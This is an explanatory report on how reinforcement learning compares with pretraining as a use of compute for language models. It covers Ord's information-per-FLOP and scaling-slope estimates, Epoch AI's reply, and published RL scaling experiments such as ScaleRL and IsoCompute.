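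Learning from the world may also be limited more by time than by compute. Silver and Sutton note that drug trials can't finish overnight. A health assistant that waits three months for a result uses almost no FLOPs while it waits, so experience could supply much of what a model learns without using an equally large share of compute.

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to RL, raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake". But Sutton conceded in a July 2026 talk that nobody can build his proposed design yet and that human-level AI might take another 5,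 10 or 20 years (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). His program therefore offers little guidance on how to divide the next language model's training run.

### AlphaZero and why language models need a head start

The main precedent for dropping human data comes from board games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi the same way, and found strategies that changed how people play.

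Language models can't simply learn from scratch the way a Go player can through self-play. A Go player that moves at random wins about half its games against a copy of itself, so even its first games produce useful scores. Its opponent improves as it does, which keeps the win rate near half. Go offers at most 361 points to play on, while a language model might choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. With random parameters, its chance of writing one particular 10-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Virtually every attempt would fail, leaving RL with too few successes to start learning.

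Go also has a perfect simulator and an exact definition of winning. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained under such conditions never progressed to open-ended problems, and that human data gave language models their breadth.

Pretraining gives RL some correct answers to learn from at the start. R1-Zero's base model already got 15.6% on AIME, so a group of 16 attempts at a question of that difficulty would contain two or three right answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, uses this to explain why RL needed millions of hours of play to learn simple Atari games but can improve a language model within tens of updates. The Atari agents had to learn everything from the rewards, while a pretrained model already has a huge range of behaviors and RL only has to adjust which ones it uses.

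Some researchers try to recreate self-play by having a language model write its own tasks. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that the tasks must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. In Go, a matched opponent automatically keeps the difficulty right.

Like AlphaGo and AlphaProof, language models have so far learned from human data first and from experience second. This order does not limit reinforcement learning's share of compute, because a model trained on a small amount of human data can then learn from a very large amount of experience.

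### Information per FLOP

The philosopher Toby Ord makes the opposing argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares how many bits of information the two kinds of training can give a model. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, every token corrects the model. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that knows how common each token is needs only about 11, and one that also uses the preceding text needs about 3 for most of training. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets one result per rollout. If it passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

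*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This peaks at 1 bit when the model passes half the time and falls to 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 1% or 99%.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* derives the same limit from the RL update. The update multiplies the rollout's advantage by a direction in which to change the parameters to make that rollout more likely. The direction depends only on the model and the rollout, so all the update's information about which behavior earns reward comes from the advantage, which is a single number regardless of the rollout's length.

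To get a rate per FLOP, let *N* be the number of active parameters and *L* the rollout length in tokens. Pretraining provides 3 bits for 6*N* FLOP, and RL provides at most *H*(*p*) bits for 8*NL* FLOP. Pretraining's advantage is

(3 / 6*N*) ÷ (*H*(*p*) / 8*NL*) = 4*L* / *H*(*p*).

It grows in proportion to rollout length. The table shows what would have happened if DeepSeek had matched V3's pretraining compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with RL on the same model at a 50% pass rate. The table ignores attention, and including it would make the longer rollouts look worse.

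| | Pretraining | RL, 10,000-token rollouts | RL, 1-million-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 11 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Rollouts | none | 1.1 billion | 11 million |
| Most information available | 44 trillion bits | 1.1 billion bits | 11 million bits |
| Pretraining's advantage per FLOP | | 40,000 times | 4 million times |

In the right-hand column, the model gets only about twice as many scored attempts as R1-Zero did, for more than 500 times the compute.

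Ord chose 10,000 tokens as a rough rollout length for reasoning problems around the time of OpenAI's o1. The one-million-token figure is a guess at how much o3 wrote on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. In 2025 the evaluation group METR found that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every seven months. If rollouts lengthened at the same pace, RL's information per FLOP would fall tenfold in about two years.

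### What the bit count leaves out

The estimate of 3 bits per token for pretraining is probably too high. Ord checks it against GPT-4's size, assuming about 10¹² parameters of 30 bits each and 10¹³ training tokens, which is enough to store 3 bits per token. But *LoRA Without Regret* cites research showing that networks store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would be enough for 0.2 bits per token. Much of the unpredictable information in text is also unlearnable, such as the random characters in a password. Reducing the estimate fifteenfold still leaves pretraining about 2,700 times ahead at 10,000 tokens and 270,000 times ahead at a million.

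The bigger problem is that some bits improve a model more than others. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts gave it at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose about fivefold. V3's pretraining offered about 8 million times as much information. If progress were proportional to bits, the RL would have had no noticeable effect. A pass-or-fail score is entirely about the task, whereas most of the corrections in pretraining concern details such as the wording of a web comment. Ord makes this point too.

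Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, show that a useful change to a model can take very little information. They froze an open model with 7.6 billion parameters and used RL to train just 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on example solutions reached only 83%. Some of the gain may come from answer format, because the paper also lists the untrained model at 88% under a different test setup. But when they trained on harder problems, 13 numbers still raised the average over six benchmarks from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% for RL on the whole model.

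That result also suggests that RL was mostly selecting abilities the model already had. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this limit. It argues that a few well-targeted bits are enough when the base model is already close to the desired behavior, but that they could never teach it a language. The bit count is a better guide to learning arbitrary facts. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a toy experiment with 60 training runs in which a model had to memorize a number between 1 and *N*. The number of attempts it needed did not depend on *N* when it was shown the answer, but grew with *N* when it was told only whether its guess was right. Much factual knowledge is more like that number than like a problem-solving habit, which helps explain why general-purpose models depend on pretraining for it.

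An information limit is also only an upper bound on learning, and real training may fall far below it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* comes close to a direct test. The company trained a small model on mathematics by RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy wrote its own attempts, and the teacher scored every token. The copy matched the teacher in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. The bit count would suggest an even larger saving, by a factor in the thousands, because rollouts could be up to about 8,000 tokens long. The teacher also had to find the strategy by RL first. The company concludes that RL uses most of its compute on search, and a bit count does not account for failed attempts along the way.

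Developers can also raise the ceiling, for example by giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for teaching a very small model to answer questions with a search tool. Rewarding only exact answers did worst in all three repetitions, even when the test also counted only exact answers. The study covers one model and one training set, and the cause of the result is uncertain. As tasks get longer, though, a richer final score soon can't keep up. A score stored in 32 bits can carry at most 32 bits of information, and Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Checks during the task scale better. One pass/fail check every 10,000 tokens would give a million-token rollout up to 100 bits, which restores the shorter task's rate of information per token. But it is hard to find checks that reliably indicate progress.

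The environment provides far more information than the score. When a program crashes, the error message often shows what went wrong, but the usual RL update uses only the final score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the problem to this bottleneck rather than to RL itself, and uses the text as a denser training signal. A model could also learn to predict what its environment will do next, which would give it a correction on every token it observes, as in pretraining. Silver and Sutton propose something similar, called a world model, and *LoRA Without Regret* names such methods as a likely exception to the one-bit limit. Ord's calculation is therefore a good criticism of today's pass-or-fail training on long tasks, but a much weaker one of learning from experience in general.

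### What longer tasks would do to the RL share

Silver and Sutton's argument implies that RL's share of training compute will rise as tasks get longer. People publish finished programs and papers, but seldom a full record of the months of decisions and mistakes behind them, so models can learn less from imitation on long projects.

Ord's argument is consistent with either a rising or a falling RL share of training compute. If developers put each FLOP where it teaches the most, falling information per FLOP should send compute back to pretraining. But if they need a certain number of scored attempts to teach a valuable skill, longer tasks increase the compute per attempt and RL's share rises. Suppose a model of V3's size needs the same 5.3 million rollouts as R1-Zero, however long the tasks are. RL's share of the combined pretraining and RL compute would be 0.5% at 10,000 tokens per rollout,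 32% at 1 million and 83% at 10 million. A rising share could therefore mean that RL has become more useful, or only that each attempt takes more compute. Distinguishing the two requires measured returns to RL compute, such as those Ord estimates from published performance curves.

Better pretraining could also limit the share of compute spent on experience by making long tasks learnable. If a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, it completes the task about once in 23,000 attempts, and RL gets almost no signal. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time, close to the success rate at which RL learns most. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* gives this as a reason for the growth of mid-training, which shows the model examples of the desired behavior before RL begins.

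Silver and Sutton's case would look weaker if more human text kept improving models on long tasks as much per FLOP as RL did, or if RL stalled at the level of the best human work. A developer could test Ord's argument by training one model on tasks of similar difficulty but very different rollout lengths, with a single pass-or-fail score at the end of each. If information is the bottleneck, progress per FLOP should fall roughly in proportion to length. Ord also suspects that RL produces deep skill in the areas developers train on and little elsewhere, as when DeepMind's Atari agents got worse at learning one game after training on another. Large gains in fields far from the RL tasks would count against that, unless better pretraining caused them.

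## Returns estimated from published performance curves

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, written a month after his argument about information per FLOP, Ord estimated RL's actual returns from scores OpenAI had published. He concluded that RL compute must increase about 10,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, the compute used to run a model, and about 1,000,000 times to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining. The first estimate relies on charts of scores on one mathematics exam, and the second also relies on a conversion rate between inference and pretraining compute that Ord took from work on other systems.

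### Reading the o1 charts

The charts come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Both show the model's accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against compute on a logarithmic axis. In one chart the compute is RL training, and in the other it is the thinking the model does before it answers. The points in each lie close to a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points:

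score ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute).

Over a hundredfold increase, more thinking took the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL took it from about 33% to 66%. The slope *b* is therefore 30 points per tenfold increase for inference and 16.5 for RL, which Ord treats as half. At half the slope, the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases, so four instead of two, or 10,000 times more RL. (Without the rounding, 60 points at 16.5 each is 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times.)

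Ord finds a similar inference slope for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. For some other combinations of model and benchmark, scores rise more slowly or level off below 80%. There is much less evidence for the RL slope, because developers usually keep their training curves secret.

The RL chart may also make RL look more effective than it is. Ord had earlier found that most of the gain from a base model to a reasoning model came from using chains of thought about 30 times longer, with a smaller gain at equal length. If o1's chains of thought also grew longer during training, part of its rise from 33% to 66% came from extra inference.

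### The checks against o3 and GPT-5

The chart from o3's launch gives a second measurement of the slope. The AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. This is close to the 16.5 points from the first chart and covers a much wider range of compute. The o3 chart is the best evidence for the estimate, though it comes from the same developer and uses another version of the same exam.

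Ord also compares whole models. If RL has half the slope of inference, 10 times more RL should improve scores as much as √10, or about 3, times more thinking. The tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 fits this. On OpenAI's plot of scores against thinking, o3 matches o1 with about a third as much thinking. GPT-5 likewise matches o3's scores with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

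The GPT-5 comparison hardly tests the rule, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL went into the model. Ord says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase, which is what the rule predicts. If o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a base model, as Kourabi and Patel claim, better pretraining can't explain the savings, but better RL algorithms or training that rewards short answers still could.

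Ord extends the estimate to other developers, arguing that none can be scaling much better than OpenAI because their models are about as good. This doesn't follow, because a developer with a steeper RL curve could have reached the same level with less RL compute.

### From inference to pretraining

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pretraining compute, and Ord wanted to know how much RL would give a similar jump. No chart compares the two directly, so he went by way of inference. A 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 report, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, both suggest, on Ord's reading, that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Putting this together with the o1 result,

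100× pretraining ≈ 10³× inference ≈ (10³)²× RL = 1,000,000× RL.

| Exchange rate | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 100× inference ≈ 10,000× RL | Slopes of OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts | Measured on AIME, then rounded |
| 3× inference ≈ 10× RL, o1 to o3 | Scores at different amounts of thinking | Measured; OpenAI reported the tenfold increase |
| 3× inference ≈ 10× RL, o3 to GPT-5 | Scores at different token counts | Token savings measured, RL increase assumed |
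| 100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× inference | Jones and Epoch AI | Borrowed |
| 100× pretraining ≈ 1,000,000× RL | The o1 rate applied to the borrowed one | Calculated |

Ord calls the last step an educated guess, and small differences in the borrowed rate change its result a lot. Epoch AI's report found that the tradeoff varies by technique and domain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes the report's estimate as 10 to 100 times more inference for every tenfold saving in training. A hundredfold saving would then take 100 to 10,000 times more inference, which under Ord's rule means 10,000 to 100 million times more RL.

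MIRI also checked the estimate on GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, one model needed 111,300 tokens, while a model with a tenth of its training compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although MIRI reports a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be about 25 times. If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 14 times more tokens, then 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to about 200 times more inference, and to about 43,000 times more RL rather than a million. One benchmark isn't enough to establish the rate, but the difference shows that the million-fold figure shouldn't be taken literally.

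### Why RL's slope might be half as steep

Ord notes that such poor returns fit RL's low information per FLOP, but that alone can't explain the shallow slope. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than another method to reach any given score, its line on a logarithmic chart would be further to the right but just as steep. For the line to be shallower, the model has to learn less from each FLOP as training goes on.

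Lengthening rollouts would do this. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, R1-Zero's average response grew in a nearly straight line, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 updates. Suppose length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, *n*. The compute for each update grows in proportion too, so total compute is

*C* ∝ 1 + 2 + … + *n* ≈ *n*²/2, and therefore *n* ∝ √*C*.

A hundred times more compute then pays for only 10 times more updates. If the score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in updates, it rises by *b*/2 for every tenfold increase in compute:

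score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n* = *a*′ + (*b*/2) log₁₀ *C*.

More generally, if length grows as *n* to the power *k*, the slope is divided by *k* + 1.

This produces exactly the factor of two that Ord found, but only if o1's rollouts lengthened as R1-Zero's did and its score would otherwise have risen as steeply with updates as with thinking. There is no public evidence for either condition. Even if both held, part of the gap with pretraining would remain unexplained. In Ord's chain of reasoning, RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the borrowed rate.

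Rollouts don't always lengthen this fast. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, extended two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model from 200 updates to 350, and total chip-hours nearly doubled. If 1.75 times as many updates take twice the compute, compute grows roughly as the number of updates to the power 1.24, which would lower the slope by about a fifth instead of a half. Their cap of 16,384 tokens per response may have limited this growth.

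Developers now deliberately discourage long responses. Microsoft AI applies a penalty that grows with the length of the response and with how often the model solves the problem, so the model learns to be brief on easy problems but can still think at length on hard ones. Cursor does something similar for Composer 2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, under a penalty on thinking time, the model first improved on AIME by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. While the answers are getting shorter, each update takes less compute, which is the opposite of what the square-root explanation assumes.

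Penalizing length has limits, however, because hard problems seem to need long attempts. Microsoft AI raised its cap on rollout length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, and dropped the penalty for the last stage.

A shortage of tasks could also flatten the line. When RL took little compute, adding more compute was easier than adding good tasks, and a model trained too long on a narrow set of tasks improves less and less on an outside test. More varied tasks would correct this, but longer tasks would keep the slope low.

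### Epoch AI's reply

The main published reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Epoch AI concedes that more inference is often more efficient than more RL when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking. It also concedes that RL makes new tasks possible largely by enabling the model to use longer outputs productively. Users pay for those outputs every time, whereas a developer pays for training once.

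Epoch AI questions how far the 10,000 figure can be trusted, because Ord estimated slopes from a small number of points, on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and without details that often change such trends. Estimating a slope requires only relative compute, so the unnumbered axis is a smaller problem than it looks. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 paper version of Ord's essay, reproduces a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. But the data is thin. An AIME exam has 15 problems, so the whole RL effect in the first chart is an increase from about 5 right answers to about 10.

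Epoch AI's stronger point is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In the ScaleRL experiments, a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would halve the exponent in Ord's estimates. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference would then take 100 times more RL instead of 10,000, and matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 times more RL instead of 1,000,000.

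Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small share of training compute, and that algorithms, tasks and environments have probably improved a lot since. This is plausible, but Epoch AI doesn't support it with a curve from a leading model. Pretraining has improved too. Meta reports that its new recipe matches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. A 2024 exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute could therefore be too high or too low now.

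Epoch AI also points out that much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to new domains rather than pushing mathematics and coding as far as they will go. A curve for one exam doesn't measure progress in those new domains. If a developer increased RL compute tenfold and used all the extra on accounting and legal research, the AIME score might not move, and Ord's method would then show no return on the added compute. His rate is best understood as the compute needed to improve at something the model already practices.

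Epoch AI also responds to Ord's worry that RL leaves users paying for ever longer chains of thought. It argues that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly, using the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Scoring about 27% took roughly 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year at that pace.

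Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of having a model do a given task falls 5- to 10-fold per year, because of smaller models that imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning, better software and cheaper chips. At the 10-fold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

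This is a good answer to the claim that inference costs will persist, but it doesn't address whether RL has a shallow slope. A frontier developer must still choose between more RL and more thinking for tasks that nobody can yet do cheaply. Faster generation doesn't clearly favor inference, because it also makes rollouts cheaper.

### RL curves published in 2026

RL curves from 2026 mostly have the shape that Ord assumed, but none of them can be used to test his exchange rates. Meta shows Muse Spark's success rate on training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of RL updates, both for single attempts and for at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks not seen in training also rises smoothly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* shows steady gains during RL in both the average score and the best of several attempts. Because the multiple-attempt results improved too, RL did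 more than make these models more consistent at what they could already do.

Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over thousands of updates on AIME 2025 and on harder programming problems. Its mathematics curve joins separate runs. When training became unstable or a better base model was ready, the company fine-tuned a base model on rollouts from the earlier RL and resumed training. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from pretraining. The curve is also plotted against updates, and each update took more compute as training went on. The rollout cap was 16 times higher at the end than at the start, so the line would probably be shallower if the axis showed FLOP.

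Cheng and colleagues measured compute in chip-hours and tested whether early results predict later ones. They trained one copy of their model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some coding. They then fitted both a straight line in log compute and an S-shaped curve that levels off to the first 200 updates. Both formulas fitted almost perfectly. When they nearly doubled the compute, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line. The other model began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

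A doubling covers very little of the range that matters to Ord, since the RL increase he calls infeasible is a millionfold. Still, the result suggests that a straight line may overstate returns over long ranges. Ord presumes that the straight lines are the middle of S-curves, in which case, past the middle, further RL on the same tasks would return even less than his rates imply.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from extra thinking at about the length of the longest attempts in their training, while some newer models keep improving well past that point. This strengthens the case for using compute on inference instead of RL. It could also help RL, because a developer could train on shorter rollouts and still get a model that benefits from much longer ones. That would avoid some of the lengthening that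 may have halved the slope.

MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, according to Microsoft AI, which leaves almost no room to measure gains from another tenfold increase in RL compute. In November 2025, Ord expected "another jump or two" in reasoning from 10 or 100 times more RL before the easy gains ended. Checking that forecast would require a leading model's scores on a harder test, plotted against its RL compute in FLOP, with the amount of thinking held fixed.

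## Experiments on reinforcement learning with a fixed base model

The charts behind Ord's estimates describe a few commercial models whose developers keep the training secret. Researchers can get cleaner curves by training one pretrained model with RL many times, changing one thing at a time. They use smaller models than the leading companies and mostly train them on mathematics, but they report their compute and settings. On a given model and set of problems, scores rise quickly at first and then level off. The level they reach depends partly on the RL method and heavily on the starting model.

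### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how scores grow with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, after a round of fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate *R*. An S-shaped curve in training compute *C* fits the results:

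*R* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*C*ₘ / *C*)ᴮ).

*R₀* is the pass rate before RL. *A* is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never passes. *C*ₘ is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. *B* is the steepness, or how quickly the score climbs from near the bottom to near the top.

The researchers combined the best settings they found into a method called ScaleRL. In its standard run, the ceiling is 61%, the midpoint 2,542 chip-hours and the steepness 1.92. By the formula, the model makes 90% of its total gain in the first 8,000 chip-hours, 97% in the first 16,000 and 99% by ten times the midpoint, so further training can add at most the last 1%.

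Near the midpoint, the curve is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, like the lines Ord measured for o1 and o3. Its slope there is about 0.58 × *B* × (*A* − *R₀*) per tenfold increase in compute, so raising the ceiling also makes the line steeper. Researchers who see only a straight stretch cannot easily tell how close the ceiling is.

This ceiling applies to one model trained on one set of problems and tested on similar ones, not to RL in general. The first pass through the problems took about 1,500 chip-hours, so most of the standard run repeated problems the model had already seen. New or harder problems might have kept the scores rising.

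### What raises the ceiling

The table shows the fitted curves for the standard run and three variations.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint, chip-hours | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, up to 14,000 tokens per rollout, 768 rollouts per update | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
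| Larger model (Meta's Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches slow learning at first but lead to higher final performance, so a developer who compared methods only on short runs would choose the wrong ones. The larger model has by far the highest performance ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

Details of the algorithm can matter as much. The chips that generate rollouts run different software from the chips that train on them, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the model's last layer more precisely reduces this mismatch, and in an early version of the method it raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A newer learning rule, CISPO, also reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Under both rules, the model trains on rollouts generated by a slightly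 older version of itself. DAPO can exclude tokens whose probability has changed too much since then, while CISPO still trains on them but limits their weight.

Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average over tokens, how to scale the advantages, and whether to penalize long responses. Letting some chips generate rollouts continuously while others train, instead of alternating between generation and training, also greatly reduced idle time.

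The two groups of choices aren't clearly separate, though. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL method and undid one choice at a time, every version had nearly the same ceiling, within the 2 percentage points by which identical runs can differ. Going back to DAPO cut the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling. A poor method can keep a model well below what it could reach, but refining a good method mostly saves compute. Among the later experiments, changing the model affected the ceiling most.

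### Predicting long runs from short ones

If the curve is reliable, developers can stop weak methods early and estimate what a long run will achieve. Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on a run of 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, though on newer chips. They fitted it to the first 50,000 and correctly predicted the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, they predicted results at 45,000 chip-hours from the first 16,000. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse on the 100,000-hour run, putting the ceiling at 100% when the scores leveled off near 65%.

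These tests were easier than they sound. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its gain after 50,000 chip-hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run added at most 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no change would have been almost as accurate. Predicting the ceiling from results before the midpoint would be more impressive.

The formula can't predict breakdowns either. The version of GRPO used for DeepSeek-R1 became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours in this setup, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

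### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead of the method. They used GRPO to train the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They then measured the error rate *L*, the fraction of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong. For each size, a straight line fits the logarithms of error and compute:

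log *L* = constant − *k* log *C*, where *k* = *K* / (1 + *N₀* / *N*).

*N* is the number of parameters, and *k* measures how much the model learns from additional compute. *k* rises with model size but cannot exceed *K*. For the base models, one fit gives *K* = 0.135 and *N₀* = 13.1 billion. The middle columns of the table follow from these values.

| Parameters | *k* | Errors removed by 10 times more RL compute | Pass rate at the end of training |
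|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 54% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 61% |

Larger models learn more from the same increase in compute, but the advantage shrinks beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model is ahead of the largest one because each update takes less than half as much compute, so it gets more of them. Returns are low even for the largest model, which would need about 430 times more RL compute to halve its errors if its trend continued. The shallow slopes Ord described therefore don't seem to be unique to OpenAI.

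A straight line of this kind has no ceiling, which seems to contradict the S-shaped curve. But in the paper's appendix, an S-shaped formula with a minimum error rate also fits the results well. Each run covers too narrow a range of compute to show which shape is right.

Tan and colleagues count the compute for learning from rollouts but not for generating them. Including generation would add roughly a third at every model size, so it would hardly change the slopes. Leaving out pretraining compute matters more. If all the Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text, pretraining the 72-billion-parameter model took about ten times as much compute as pretraining the 7-billion-parameter one. The table therefore shows that RL works better on a model that has had more pretraining compute, which supports more pretraining as much as it supports more RL.

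The benefit of more RL compute depends on the model family as well as the model's size. In the versions already trained to follow instructions, ten times more RL compute removes about 21% of the largest Qwen model's errors, but only 16% of the errors of a Llama 3 model of nearly the same size.

The paper's most encouraging result for RL is that a set of good problems can support much more training than a single pass. The researchers kept the total number of training examples fixed but drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting, meaning the model got worse on new problems.

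The skills transferred poorly, however. RL on mathematics improved scores on other mathematics tests but barely changed them on programming and science, and some larger models got worse at logic puzzles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng et al.) found that transfer also depends on the starting model. After RL on the same mathematics problems, the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. If broad ability requires separate practice in each field, a general-purpose model could need many times the RL compute that one field takes.

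### Dividing the RL budget

An RL budget can pay for more problems, more attempts at each problem, or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, compared these uses in experiments that took about 120,000 chip-hours, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the budget in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates.

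With 32 problems per update, each update uses 256 rollouts at 8 attempts per problem and 16,384 at 512 attempts. The second setting therefore uses up the rollout budget in 1/64 as many updates.

On small budgets, few attempts per problem and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts rose and then leveled off, at about 512 for problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. It leveled off at a lower number for problems that the model solved at most one time in 16, because very large groups wasted attempts on problems it never solved. On the easier set, varying the number of problems per update changed the score by about 2%, compared with 9% for the number of attempts per problem.

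On the easier problem set, more attempts mostly make the model succeed every time instead of some of the time. On the hard set, they produce rare successes that the model can learn from. More attempts also reduce interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another.

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem had almost no effect, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total number of attempts per update fixed. Tan and colleagues tried 4 to 32 and, like the *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that larger numbers work better only with more compute. A developer short of good problems can use compute on extra attempts as well as extra passes, but extra attempts also have a limit. When the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments used 500 problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts leveled off at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

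Scoring can also use a large share of the compute. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided a fixed number of FLOPs among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. When simple rules did the scoring, the best runs of the 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of the compute for updates. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the reasoning, the figure was about 44%. The reward model was using compute that would otherwise have gone to rollouts and updates, so the lower figure doesn't mean the model needed less learning.

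The compute-intensive scoring made little difference to accuracy. The best model trained with it solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, compared with 70.8% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. The standard error on a test of that size is about 2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study used only two attempts per problem and repeated few runs, so it is too small to give a general rule for dividing RL compute. But it shows that two models with the same RL compute, and hence the same RL share, can have had very different amounts of practice.

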